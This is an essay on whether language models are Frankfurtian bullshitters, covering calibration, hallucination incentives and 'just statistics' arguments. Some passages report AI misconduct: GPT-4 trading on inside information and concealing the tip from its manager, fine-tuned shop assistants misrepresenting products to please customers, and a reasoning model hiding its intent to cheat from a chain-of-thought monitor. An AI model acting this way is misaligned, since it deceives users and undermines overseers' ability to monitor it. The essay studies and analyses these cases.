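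Hicks, Humphries and Slater are certain that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and suggest more cautiously that it may produce hard bullshit too. They argue that its function is to seem like a speaker with beliefs and purposes, so if a function can count as an intention, it intends to mislead people about what it is. They also point out that a person who hands in a chatbot's essay as their own is bullshitting, whether or not the program is. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, settled on a similar description, "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy".

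One objection is that indifference to truth can't be enough to make something a bullshitter, because a rock is indifferent to truth too. "ChatGPT is bullshit" answers that a rock doesn't write anything, while ChatGPT produces sentences that look like statements of fact, and its makers built it to make them convincing.

They reject the word "lying" because a liar believes that a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it, and they doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs. They also reject "hallucination". Their version for general readers, Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there because his senses have stopped working properly. ChatGPT has no senses, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so nothing unusual has happened when it makes a mistake. The Bachelor's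 *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in a college newspaper, still makes this complaint about the word.

*ChatGPT is bullshit* argues that the choice of word matters because policymakers, investors and the public mostly know these systems through metaphors. If a false answer is a hallucination, the obvious remedy is to give the model better information, for instance by connecting it to a database. According to the paper, such attempts had mostly failed, since the model would only use the database to make its text more convincing. The word "hallucination" also lets a company blame the model for errors that are the company's responsibility. Hicks told Fast Company, for *Why experts are using the word 'bullshit' to describe AI's flaws*, that the blunter word would help consumers and regulators see why the errors keep happening.

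The pessimism about databases has aged badly. Search results greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on questions about changing facts, as the FreshQA test showed.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "doesn't intend to say true things" to "is indifferent to truth". "Indifferent" can mean that something lacks a caring attitude, or that its output would be the same whatever the facts were. A thermometer is indifferent in the first sense but not the second, since its reading depends on the temperature. If ChatGPT has no mind, it is automatically indifferent in the first sense, but nothing follows about whether to trust it. The student in the seminar is unreliable because she is indifferent in the second sense, and establishing that about a chatbot requires measurement, not just a definition.

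### Four replies

In a reply published later in 2024, Sarah Fisher denies that a language model is a speaker. The wind in the trees can sound like someone saying "shh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but no one has said anything in either case. If a model has no intentions, it doesn't say anything either, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher doesn't mean this as a defense of chatbots, and proposes a substitute called mindless bullshitting, which means answering a request for facts with a statement the system hasn't assessed for truth.

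This kind of bullshitting, unlike the original kind, can be fixed. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a countryside visit in the summer of 1992, with a crowd of photographers and a soaked but good-natured Major. Asked again a month later, it said it knew of no such incident. Fisher doesn't know what had changed but takes the second answer as a sign of what checks, such as web retrieval and calculation software, could do. Even a poor check would be enough, because people who rely on a bad newspaper are mistaken rather than bullshitting.

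Fisher's point about speakers is fair, but the substitute definition keeps most of what Hicks and his co-authors wanted to say. It does weaken their claim that *everything* ChatGPT writes is bullshit, because on Fisher's definition that depends on whether a given system assesses the truth of a given answer. Fisher assumes that next-word prediction by itself involves no such assessment, which is an assumption about what happens inside the model.

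Daniel Tigard disputes the claim that indifference to truth is enough to make a language model a bullshitter. According to the abstract and summary in Ethical Psychology's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), Tigard argues that recent writers reach their verdict too quickly, because a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense has aims and a language model has none. Frankfurt's text supports Tigard here. The passage on Language Log describes misrepresenting one's enterprise as the bullshitter's "only indispensably distinctive characteristic", and soft bullshit leaves that out. But Frankfurt didn't apply this condition consistently. One of his examples is Fania Pascal, who told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and she was hardly trying to deceive him about her enterprise. If models really have no aims, Tigard's objection works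 against the charge of hard bullshit, but against the charge of soft bullshit it amounts to a dispute about how broadly Frankfurt's word may be used.

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) prefer to judge the text rather than the process behind it. Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*, a talk on the debate. Developers now fine-tune models for correctness, and such models appear to track the truth to some extent, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent. Comparing a model to a human bullshitter also humanizes it, because a human bullshitter could have cared about the truth. And a useful account should be able to tell good answers from bad ones, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit. In Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT is asked for five recent articles on a philosophical topic and lists five that don't exist, while Claude is asked to referee a draft paper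 and finds real flaws that its author had missed.

The first reason is the strongest, because it challenges the premise that nothing in the design aims at truth. That premise describes pretraining quite well, but not training on checkable tasks, in which a model scores only if its answer is right.

It is less clear that judging the output helps. Wyatt calls a statement bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This builds on *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, in which Cova argues that bullshit can track the truth. For example, a French waiter announces "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and brings sardines in oil. The name does correspond to the dish, but it promises more than the diner gets. This is an excellent complaint about chatbot prose, but on Wyatt's definition a careful weather forecast that turns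 out wrong, and so helps nobody, would also be bullshit. The word then means little more than "useless answer", and the definition leaves out Frankfurt's question about the speaker's relation to the truth.

Andrew Routledge's *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) argues that all three replies either fail to answer the argument on its own terms or answer it only in part. Its own rebuttal depends on what a language model's function is. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), a shorter version for people who work in universities, Routledge makes two main points, one of which is that Frankfurt's concept is moral and requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting.

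The actor is a poor parallel, though, because people routinely ask chatbots for information, which nobody asks of an actor on stage. Hicks and his co-authors could answer the actor objection by adopting Fisher's restriction to requests for facts.

Routledge's other point is stronger. A system can respond to one thing and reliably indicate another. A compass needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field, which helps a walker find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable next word in "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. I think this defeats the inference from "the model predicts text" to "the model is indifferent to truth". Hicks, Humphries and Slater had acknowledged that true sentences tend to be more likely than false ones, but they dismissed this as incidental, even though an incidental connection can still be reliable, as it is with the compass.

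A reader objected under the article that magnetic north and geographic north are different places, and that a compass becomes useless near the pole. This makes the comparison better. A predictor of text should be dependable where most writing on a subject is right, and should go wrong where the writing is sparse or where a popular error outnumbers the correction. (Routledge also thinks that the insult does harm in universities, where it encourages bans that don't work. In a 2025 survey, 88 percent of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for an assessment.)

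### Signals of truth inside a model

Something inside a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones and affects what the model writes. One might not expect this if the model's answers were independent of the truth.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite earlier research that found that signals in models' internal activity predict whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. In one such study, from 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to sort true sentences from false ones using only that activity. It was right 71 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later found that such probes often failed on negated sentences. A probe that detects truth should reverse its classification when someone adds "not" to a sentence. These probes were probably detecting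 something that usually goes along with truth, such as how familiar a sentence sounds.

Better evidence comes from the study by Lindsey and colleagues that found Claude 3.5 Haiku preparing a rhyme. They also found features that are active by default when someone asks Claude a question and that lead it to decline to answer. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates features for things Claude recognizes, and these switch the refusal off. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Claude said it didn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the recognition features, Claude said that Batkin played chess.

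So this model's willingness to answer depends on a measure of what it has stored, unlike that of the student in the seminar. But the measure is crude, because the model can recognize a name without knowing the facts about the person. When a name is just familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and little else is stored, the model is likely to invent the rest.

A broader test is **calibration**, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80 percent confidence and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can judge their own answers to some extent. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that models systematically overestimate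 how often they are right.

The stage of training explains at least part of this disagreement. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. The average gap between them was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after the post-training meant to make GPT-4 a better assistant.

### The bullshit index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and take the probability it gives to "true" as its belief, *p*. Then they record what the model claims in conversation, with *y* = 1 if it presents the statement as true and *y* = 0 if it presents it as false. The index measures how little the claims have to do with the beliefs:

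BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model presents as true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it presents as false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements the model presents as true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation, between −1 and 1.

An invented example with four statements shows how it works:

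| Statement | Belief | Honest speaker | Liar | Eager seller | Bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true | false | true | true |
| B | 0.8 | true | false | true | false |
| C | 0.2 | false | true | true | false |
| D | 0.1 | false | true | false | true |
| Correlation *r* | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 |

For the honest speaker, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and *q* is 0.5, which gives *r* = 0.7/0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99. The liar gets the same index, which fits Frankfurt's account because both speakers let their beliefs decide what they say. The bullshitter's average belief is 0.5 both for statements presented as true and for those presented as false, so the beliefs can't be inferred from the claims.

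Liang and colleagues then examined what happens when developers train a model to please people. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, in a simulated shop. A customer asks for a product with a certain feature, say a television with 8K resolution, and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of specifications. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the table to show that the feature was present, that it was absent, or nothing either way. They ran 3,600 such scenarios, and another language model judged what the assistant had claimed. This is how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature:

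| What the assistant's table showed | Before training on user satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A completely indifferent seller would have the same percentage in every row. The trained model has moved a long way toward complete indifference but hasn't quite reached it. On a scale from 0, where the claims have no connection with the table, to 1, where they match it perfectly, its score fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

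The training had much less effect on what the model could report when the researchers asked it directly. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts more than confused about them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that indifference follows from next-word prediction, because the model produced text in the same way before and after the training. It was fairly truthful until one kind of training led it to make sales pitches with little regard for the truth.

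The percentages don't establish how commercial chatbots behave, because the models are small and old, and their training rewarded how satisfied customers were before they could discover what they had bought. A developer who also rewards accuracy should get a different result. The index also can't measure the most extreme case, a seller who says yes to everything, because μ₀ is undefined when no statements are presented as false.

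The paper also sorts bullshit into types, including empty rhetoric, unverified claims and weasel words such as "studies suggest". Asking models to reason step by step before answering produced more empty rhetoric and more **paltering**, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser palters by praising a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks. But an adviser who knows which fact to leave out is paying close attention to the truth, so paltering is an odd fit for a category defined by indifference to it. The human raters also hardly agreed on what counted as each type, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. I would put more weight on the shop experiment, where a specification table determines what is true.

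### Why guessing pays

Adam Kalai, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 when his birthday was and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two stages. The first is pretraining, which they show would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of recognizing one. Take a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, and sort them with the model by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

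share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (share of mistakes when sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining.

For the birthday of someone who isn't in the training text, there is one valid date and 364 false ones. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365. It can't pick out the true date, so it fails on the true half of the test and its share of sorting mistakes is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which matches random guessing, wrong 364 times out of 365. The model is perfectly calibrated, meaning it is as uncertain as it should be, but any date it states is still almost certainly false.

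Facts that appear only once in the training text are in nearly the same position. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models are much less prone to errors on facts that follow a pattern, like spelling. This argument doesn't depend on models producing one word at a time, and Kalai and colleagues remark that people speak one word at a time too.

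A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", so the second stage of the explanation is about why post-training doesn't teach it to give that answer when it should. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is 20 percent sure of a date scores an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know. Developers choose and adjust their models to do well on these tests, so the models learn to guess, as students do in exams that don't deduct points for mistakes.

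If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so "I don't know" is a much better answer. Guessing is then the better choice only above 75 percent confidence. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the main tests to change their scoring this way, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh hundreds that reward it.

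OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA alongside the paper in September 2025. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose because they were hard for GPT-4.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Average score, 3-point penalty | −2.01 | −0.56 |

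The older o4-mini does slightly better by the usual scoring, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Both models now have successors, and the figures are a poor guide to everyday questions, which are mostly easier and whose answers a chatbot can often look up. But they show that the rate of false answers can fall by two thirds while the amount a model knows stays about the same.

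Some researchers doubt that hallucination rates can ever reach zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. But they define a hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, which would include "I don't know". The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, not that a model must present its guesses as facts.

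A student who bluffs in an exam and wants the points tries to find the most likely answer, because the exam rewards right ones. She hides how unsure she is, but she isn't indifferent to truth. So although she is one of the standard examples of a bullshitter, the guessing doesn't confirm that chatbots are bullshitters. Training on human preferences can do something worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that people who rate answers often prefer confident and fluent ones. Raters also tend to favor answers that agree with them, and where they can't check the facts, they reward whatever they like to hear. The seller in the simulated shop learned from that kind of reward, and Frankfurt's term fits it well.

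### When a model deceives

Liang and colleagues call the shop assistant's false claims deceptive, and they do look like lies. But the trained model recommended the feature most of the time whether or not it was there, so the truth had only a modest influence on what it said. A clearer case of deception would be a false statement that the model makes because of what is true.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, described a case in which GPT-4 misled its manager. They had it manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to make money. A colleague messaged it a tip about a merger that wasn't public yet, and it had been told that the company did not approve of trading on inside information. In many of the runs, it bought the shares anyway. When its manager asked why, it credited market trends and left out the tip. In notes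 the manager couldn't see, it had written that it should not reveal the source.

A system indifferent to the truth could hide the tip only by luck. GPT-4 had to use the information that there had been a tip and choose an explanation that left it out. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that GPT-4 was only continuing a familiar story about a trader who hides his wrongdoing, with no intention to deceive anyone. They may be right, but to continue the story convincingly, GPT-4 still has to keep track of what really happened, and the manager is misled either way.

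Someone who thinks of chatbots only as bullshitters will expect false statements almost anywhere, and will check names, dates and references. Those checks make sense for a model that guesses, but a model that deceives may get all of those details right and misreport only its own actions. This matters more now that agents act on people's behalf. Catching such deception requires comparing the model's account with a record of its actions, or with the signals inside the model.

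## "Just statistics": arguing from what a model is made of to what it cannot do

Someone who doubts that GPT-4 set out to deceive its manager can reply that it was just calculating likely words. That reply works equally well against anything else a chatbot does, from preparing a rhyme to helping prove a theorem, because every step really is a calculation. "Mere statistics" describes what a language model is made of, and people who use the other four images often fall back on it. They share an argument:

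1. A language model is just Y.
2. Y cannot do Z.
3. So a language model cannot do Z.

The argument is that a language model is just autocomplete, a parrot or statistics, that such a thing can't reason, plan or understand, and that the model therefore can't either. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson calls this habit "the religion of Justaism", after claims that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object that people who argue this way often don't say which capacity is missing. For example, "It can't really think" is too vague for any result to count against it.

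### What the word "just" adds

A language model is a statistical calculation. The word "just" adds that nothing else about it matters for the question, which is often false. A trained model and a copy with random parameters are the same size and do the same kinds of arithmetic, but the trained model outputs the correct answer when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, while the copy produces gibberish. "It's just arithmetic" applies equally to both, so it can't explain what either of them can do.

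A statistical model can write prose that isn't average, although the word "statistics" also makes people think of averages and leads some to conclude otherwise. For example, a model that has learned how a fair die behaves gives each number from one to six a probability of one sixth, and it never produces the average roll, 3.5. Lin attributes the familiar bland voice of chatbots largely to their makers' choices, such as cautious instructions and a low temperature.

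The premise about what Y cannot do has a different weakness. People usually support it with a simple example of Y, such as the autocomplete on a phone, and then apply it to every Y. The same form of argument gives mixed results elsewhere:

| System | "It is just ..." | "... which cannot ..." | Is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | switches turning on and off | find a checkmate | No |
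| Human brain | cells passing signals to one another | understand a sentence | No |
| Phone's word table | counts of which word followed which | make a verb agree with a noun five words back | Yes |

A large number of switches in the right arrangement can play chess, and a large number of neurons in the right arrangement can understand English, though no single switch or neuron can. Knowing what a language model is made of therefore isn't enough to tell whether it understands anything. The comparison with the brain doesn't show that it does, because a liver is also made of cells and understands nothing.

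The argument about the phone succeeds because the description is exact and leaves out nothing relevant. The table's prediction depends only on the last word, so a noun five words back can't affect it.

A famous case from the history of neural networks shows how the argument can succeed and how people overextend it. The simplest network, a single-layer perceptron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold *t*. Suppose it has to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on, with "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. It must answer yes when only one switch is on, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. It must answer no when both are off, so *t* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make it wrongly answer yes when both are on.

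Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They suspected that extra layers wouldn't help much, and many readers took the book as a judgment on neural networks in general. But adding a middle layer of two units solves the switch problem. One unit detects whether at least one switch is on, the other detects whether both are, and the network outputs yes if only the first is active. The proof was correct for single-layer perceptrons, but it didn't apply to networks with more layers.

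Some arguments of this kind succeed against language models. A model with no tools can't know about events after its training text ends unless someone tells it. Theorists have also proved that such a model can't solve some problems in a single step. Both limits apply to a precisely described system, and they may disappear once developers add a search tool or let the model write out its steps.

### Describing one system at several levels

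The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to illustrate three ways of predicting what something will do. From the **physical stance**, one could in principle work out the next move from the currents in the chips and the laws of physics, but this is hopeless in practice. From the **design stance**, one assumes that the program works as designed. An engineer who knows that it searches six moves ahead can predict that it will miss a trap eight moves ahead. From the **intentional stance**, one treats the computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. An opponent who leaves a queen undefended can expect to lose it, even without knowing how the program works.

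Several descriptions can be true of the same machine at once. Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on machine consciousness*, gives the example of a baby, who is a mass of particles, a collection of cells and the child of Mr and Mrs Jones. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten argues that the emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels, and that in one sense the brain also predicts its next sensory input.

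Which stance is useful depends on what one wants to predict. The intentional stance is usually best for guessing how an assistant will respond to a request. But no one using it would have expected GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers, which McCoy and colleagues predicted from the model's training task.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the **redescription fallacy** to argue that a system can't have some mental capacity because its operations can be described in lower-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers hitting strings. For the argument to work, a critic would also have to show that nothing fitting the lower-level description could have the capacity.

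Behavior alone doesn't settle the question, though. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would talk like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, because it only looks up stored replies. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "a language model is a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis and asking whether the evidence refutes it. They compare this to animal psychology, where researchers try a simple explanation, such as a reflex, before crediting an animal with thought.

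They conclude that language models can behave like Blockhead but can also combine patterns flexibly into something new. This conclusion is supported by simple arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model could store replies to only a tiny fraction of these texts, so it needs some other way to handle the rest. It could still look up its answer to a well-known riddle, so researchers test models on new questions.

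Hussain and colleagues find the same fallacy in arguments from the training objective. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, they write, so by the same reasoning one could call people "just next-child producers". A simple objective can produce a complicated system. They admit that the parallel is loose, partly because our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text. They also exempt from this criticism anyone who says what models lack and why, including Bender and Koller in their octopus thought experiment.

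People often cite Shanahan for the view that models only predict words, but even he rejects using it to argue what they cannot do. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets writing that many intelligent tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now prefers "cast as", a wording that still allows someone to call a model intelligent. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) adds that the reduction leaves simple questions unanswered, such as why a model writes about baseball in one case and baking in another. Next-token prediction produces both texts, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference.

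### What Chomsky said such programs could not do

On 8 March 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the *New York Times* published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and inferred from that description a list of things it could not do. They said these defects were ineradicable, so it is fair to test their claims on later models.

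| What they said such programs cannot do | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explain the rules of English syntax | False |
| Tell humanly possible languages from impossible ones | Mostly false for the models tested |
| Be limited in what they memorize | False |
| Say what could not be the case, and why | False for proofs, less clear for causes |
| Take a moral position | False as a claim about what they write |
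| Balance creativity with constraint | Too strong |

Their example from syntax was "John is too stubborn to talk to". It means that nobody can reason with John, but they thought a program might take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate". Current assistants read the sentence correctly and explain its grammar, but this is weak evidence because linguists have discussed the sentence for decades and the explanation is in the training text. In a better test, published in 2025, Gašper Beguš and two colleagues invented languages of about 40 words each, which nobody had written about, and asked models to work out the rules governing the sounds. OpenAI's o1 could state rules for these languages and did far better than earlier models.

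The claim about impossible languages comes from Chomsky's theory that people are born with a universal grammar that restricts the languages they can learn. If language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, they are little help in explaining how people learn language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether they do in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions unlike any human language. One version put the words in random order, and another put a marker for the verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the test to twelve languages and found that GPT-2 mostly separated the real languages from the impossible ones. So the models have a bias toward human-like languages, but it is weaker than the one Chomsky attributes to children.

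The claim that these programs are "unlimited" in what they can memorize was always wrong, because a model's size limits how much it can store.

Chomsky and his co-authors cared most about explanation. Anyone can predict that an apple will fall, they wrote, but thinking means being able to say that it would not have fallen without gravity. A chatbot can easily write that sentence, but it is harder to know whether it understands it. Keyon Vafa, who ran the taxi experiment, found some support for Chomsky. In 2025 he and his colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to give the force on each planet. The forces didn't follow Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems yielded different wrong laws. This is a clear case of prediction without explanation. But the network was trained only on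 orbits, and a mathematical proof is a counterexample to the general claim, because proving the Riemann hypothesis meant showing that no exception could exist.

Their evidence about morality was a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and said it had no personal perspective. They called this "moral indifference born of unintelligence". But they also wrote that its programmers had restricted what it could say about controversial subjects, and that restriction is enough to explain the answer. ChatGPT's statement that it lacks moral beliefs is no better evidence than another chatbot's claim to have them, because post-training shapes both.

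The final charge was that such programs either produce truth and falsehood alike or fail to give a definite answer. Models still do both too often. But OpenAI's results on SimpleQA showed that developers can adjust the balance between the two, so the type of program doesn't determine it.

The essay's point that children learn to talk from far less language than models do has held up well. By the age of thirteen a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. This is good evidence that children and language models learn differently, but it doesn't show what a model can or cannot do after training.

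### Two ways of explaining a mind away

Chomsky's list concerned abilities that one can test. A harder version of the argument says that a model lacks mental states such as beliefs, however well it performs. Philosophers call this view **deflationism**, and the view that models have at least some mental states **inflationism**. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two strategies that deflationists use. (Two of the four authors work at Google.)

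Grzankowski and colleagues start from the idea that a mind is the natural explanation for sensible conversation. If you had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, you would assume they had a mind even if you had never seen them. They think we should assume the same of a machine until we have a reason not to.

The **robustness strategy** looks for that reason in uneven performance. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on another's, the student probably memorized the first teacher's questions. Likewise, if a model solves a problem but fails when a detail changes, we should doubt that it has the general ability.

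Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but think people apply it too quickly, because a failure may have another cause. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. People also fail in similar ways. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. Models made the same sort of mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" They answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother even in a version where the mother died instead.

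The parallel with people is fair, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure, so someone who credits a model with an ability should say beforehand which failures would count against that claim. The cipher test meets this standard. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the message's content, which is real evidence that it had no dependable general method.

The **etiological strategy** appeals to causes, either how developers trained a model or how it produces text. In one form, the cause makes it unnecessary to posit a mental state. Next-token prediction already explains a model's words, the argument goes, so we don't need to suppose that it believes what it asserts. In the other form, the cause rules the mental state out. Bender and her co-authors argued that a model's output can't express communicative intent because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

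To show that beliefs are superfluous, a deflationist has to show that the statistical explanation of a model's output competes with the one that cites beliefs, and that it is better. Explanations at different levels usually don't compete, since a person's neurons and her reasons can both explain why she opened the fridge. Predicting the next token can even involve reasoning, since doing the logic helps to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". And although "it predicts tokens" assumes less than "it has beliefs", it fits every possible output equally well, so it doesn't help us predict which one the model will produce.

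That last point goes too far, because McCoy and colleagues did use the training objective to predict errors. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to a similar objection that such predictions come from an added hypothesis, that the model matches patterns superficially. But McCoy and colleagues added only the assumption that a network's estimates are imperfect, so their predictions came largely from the training objective.

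Their reply to the claim that training rules out mental states is more convincing. A model that predicts people's writing may well learn to represent what the writers want, and so may one trained on ratings of its answers. A critic would have to examine the model to show that it hasn't. Others say that pain requires a body, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether it does.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a **modest inflationism**, which separates mental states that require little of a system from those that require a lot, and they don't conclude that chatbots have minds like ours. On one well-known account, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being so and helps guide behavior in the right way. A language model could meet that standard, and the Othello network comes close, since changing its internal representation of the board changed its moves. Consciousness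 and moral agency require much more. For reports of feelings, they accept the etiological argument, because a model trained on countless descriptions of pain would write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

I find the distinction useful but the word "belief" risky, because it makes readers think of everything else they know about believers, just as "parrot" makes them think of what they know about parrots. Grzankowski and colleagues also treat the public's readiness to talk about chatbots' beliefs as some evidence that the concept applies. This is weak evidence, because people readily attribute understanding even to very simple programs (the Eliza effect).

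### Speakers with something at stake

The best arguments against minds in language models name something a model lacks and explain why it matters, rather than relying on the word "just". Birhane and McGann do this for language, which they see as something people do together because they have bodies, needs and something to lose. One of their examples is "algospeak". Automatic filters on social media suppress posts about death or sex, so users write "unalive" for "dead" and call sex workers "accountants". People invent such words because they badly want to keep talking, and others understand them because they share the situation. Birhane and McGann think a model might swap words when asked, but wouldn't start doing so on its own to get past a censor.

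They also compare chatting with a language model to walking through a video game that generates new landscape as the player moves. The player never reaches the edge, but the picture blurs when they get too close to an object. In ordinary conversation, people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds because they are trying to get somewhere together. They write that a language model tends to produce more landscape instead of asking for clarification.

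This part of their case can be tested. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a reasoning model whenever a monitor found signs in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating on its programming tasks but stopped writing that it intended to. It had learned to get past a censor, although the pressure came from a training signal and no community had to understand the result. Birhane and McGann also say that a user must enter the model's virtual world because the model can't enter the user's. This was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but an agent that edits someone's files acts in the user's world. Neither example shows that a model can be hungry or have a reputation, so the core of their argument about human speakers still holds.

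### The chatbot as a fictional character

In *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* (*The Atlantic*, June 2026), Chiang replaces the blurry JPEG with a character in a story. If a model receives the line "The following is a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan" and writes the dialogue, nobody thinks it has created two conscious conquerors. If the names are changed to "a helpful AI chatbot" and "a user", the model still writes both parts, and both characters are still fictional. Chiang argues that the chatbot remains a fictional character when the model stops at each of the user's turns and a person types those lines, even though the person may feel that someone is there.

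On this view, Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long document setting out the values Claude should have, is a character sheet for a role-playing game. Chiang objects to what the character says. He calls it dishonest, for example, for a chatbot to tell a grieving dog owner that it understands the loss. A search engine would instead lead the owner to a forum where people who have lost a dog describe what it was like.

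Chiang doubts that any conversation could prove a program conscious. If someone showed us a video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri, more than four light-years away, we would call it fake however sharp the picture was, because nobody has landed on Mars yet. Chiang would want to see similar intermediate steps for artificial minds. The first would be a program with a real or simulated body that survives as well as a lizard, followed by one that handles new situations like a mouse, then others with the social life of wolves and the toolmaking of chimpanzees. He thinks it would make sense to teach a program to communicate only after those steps.

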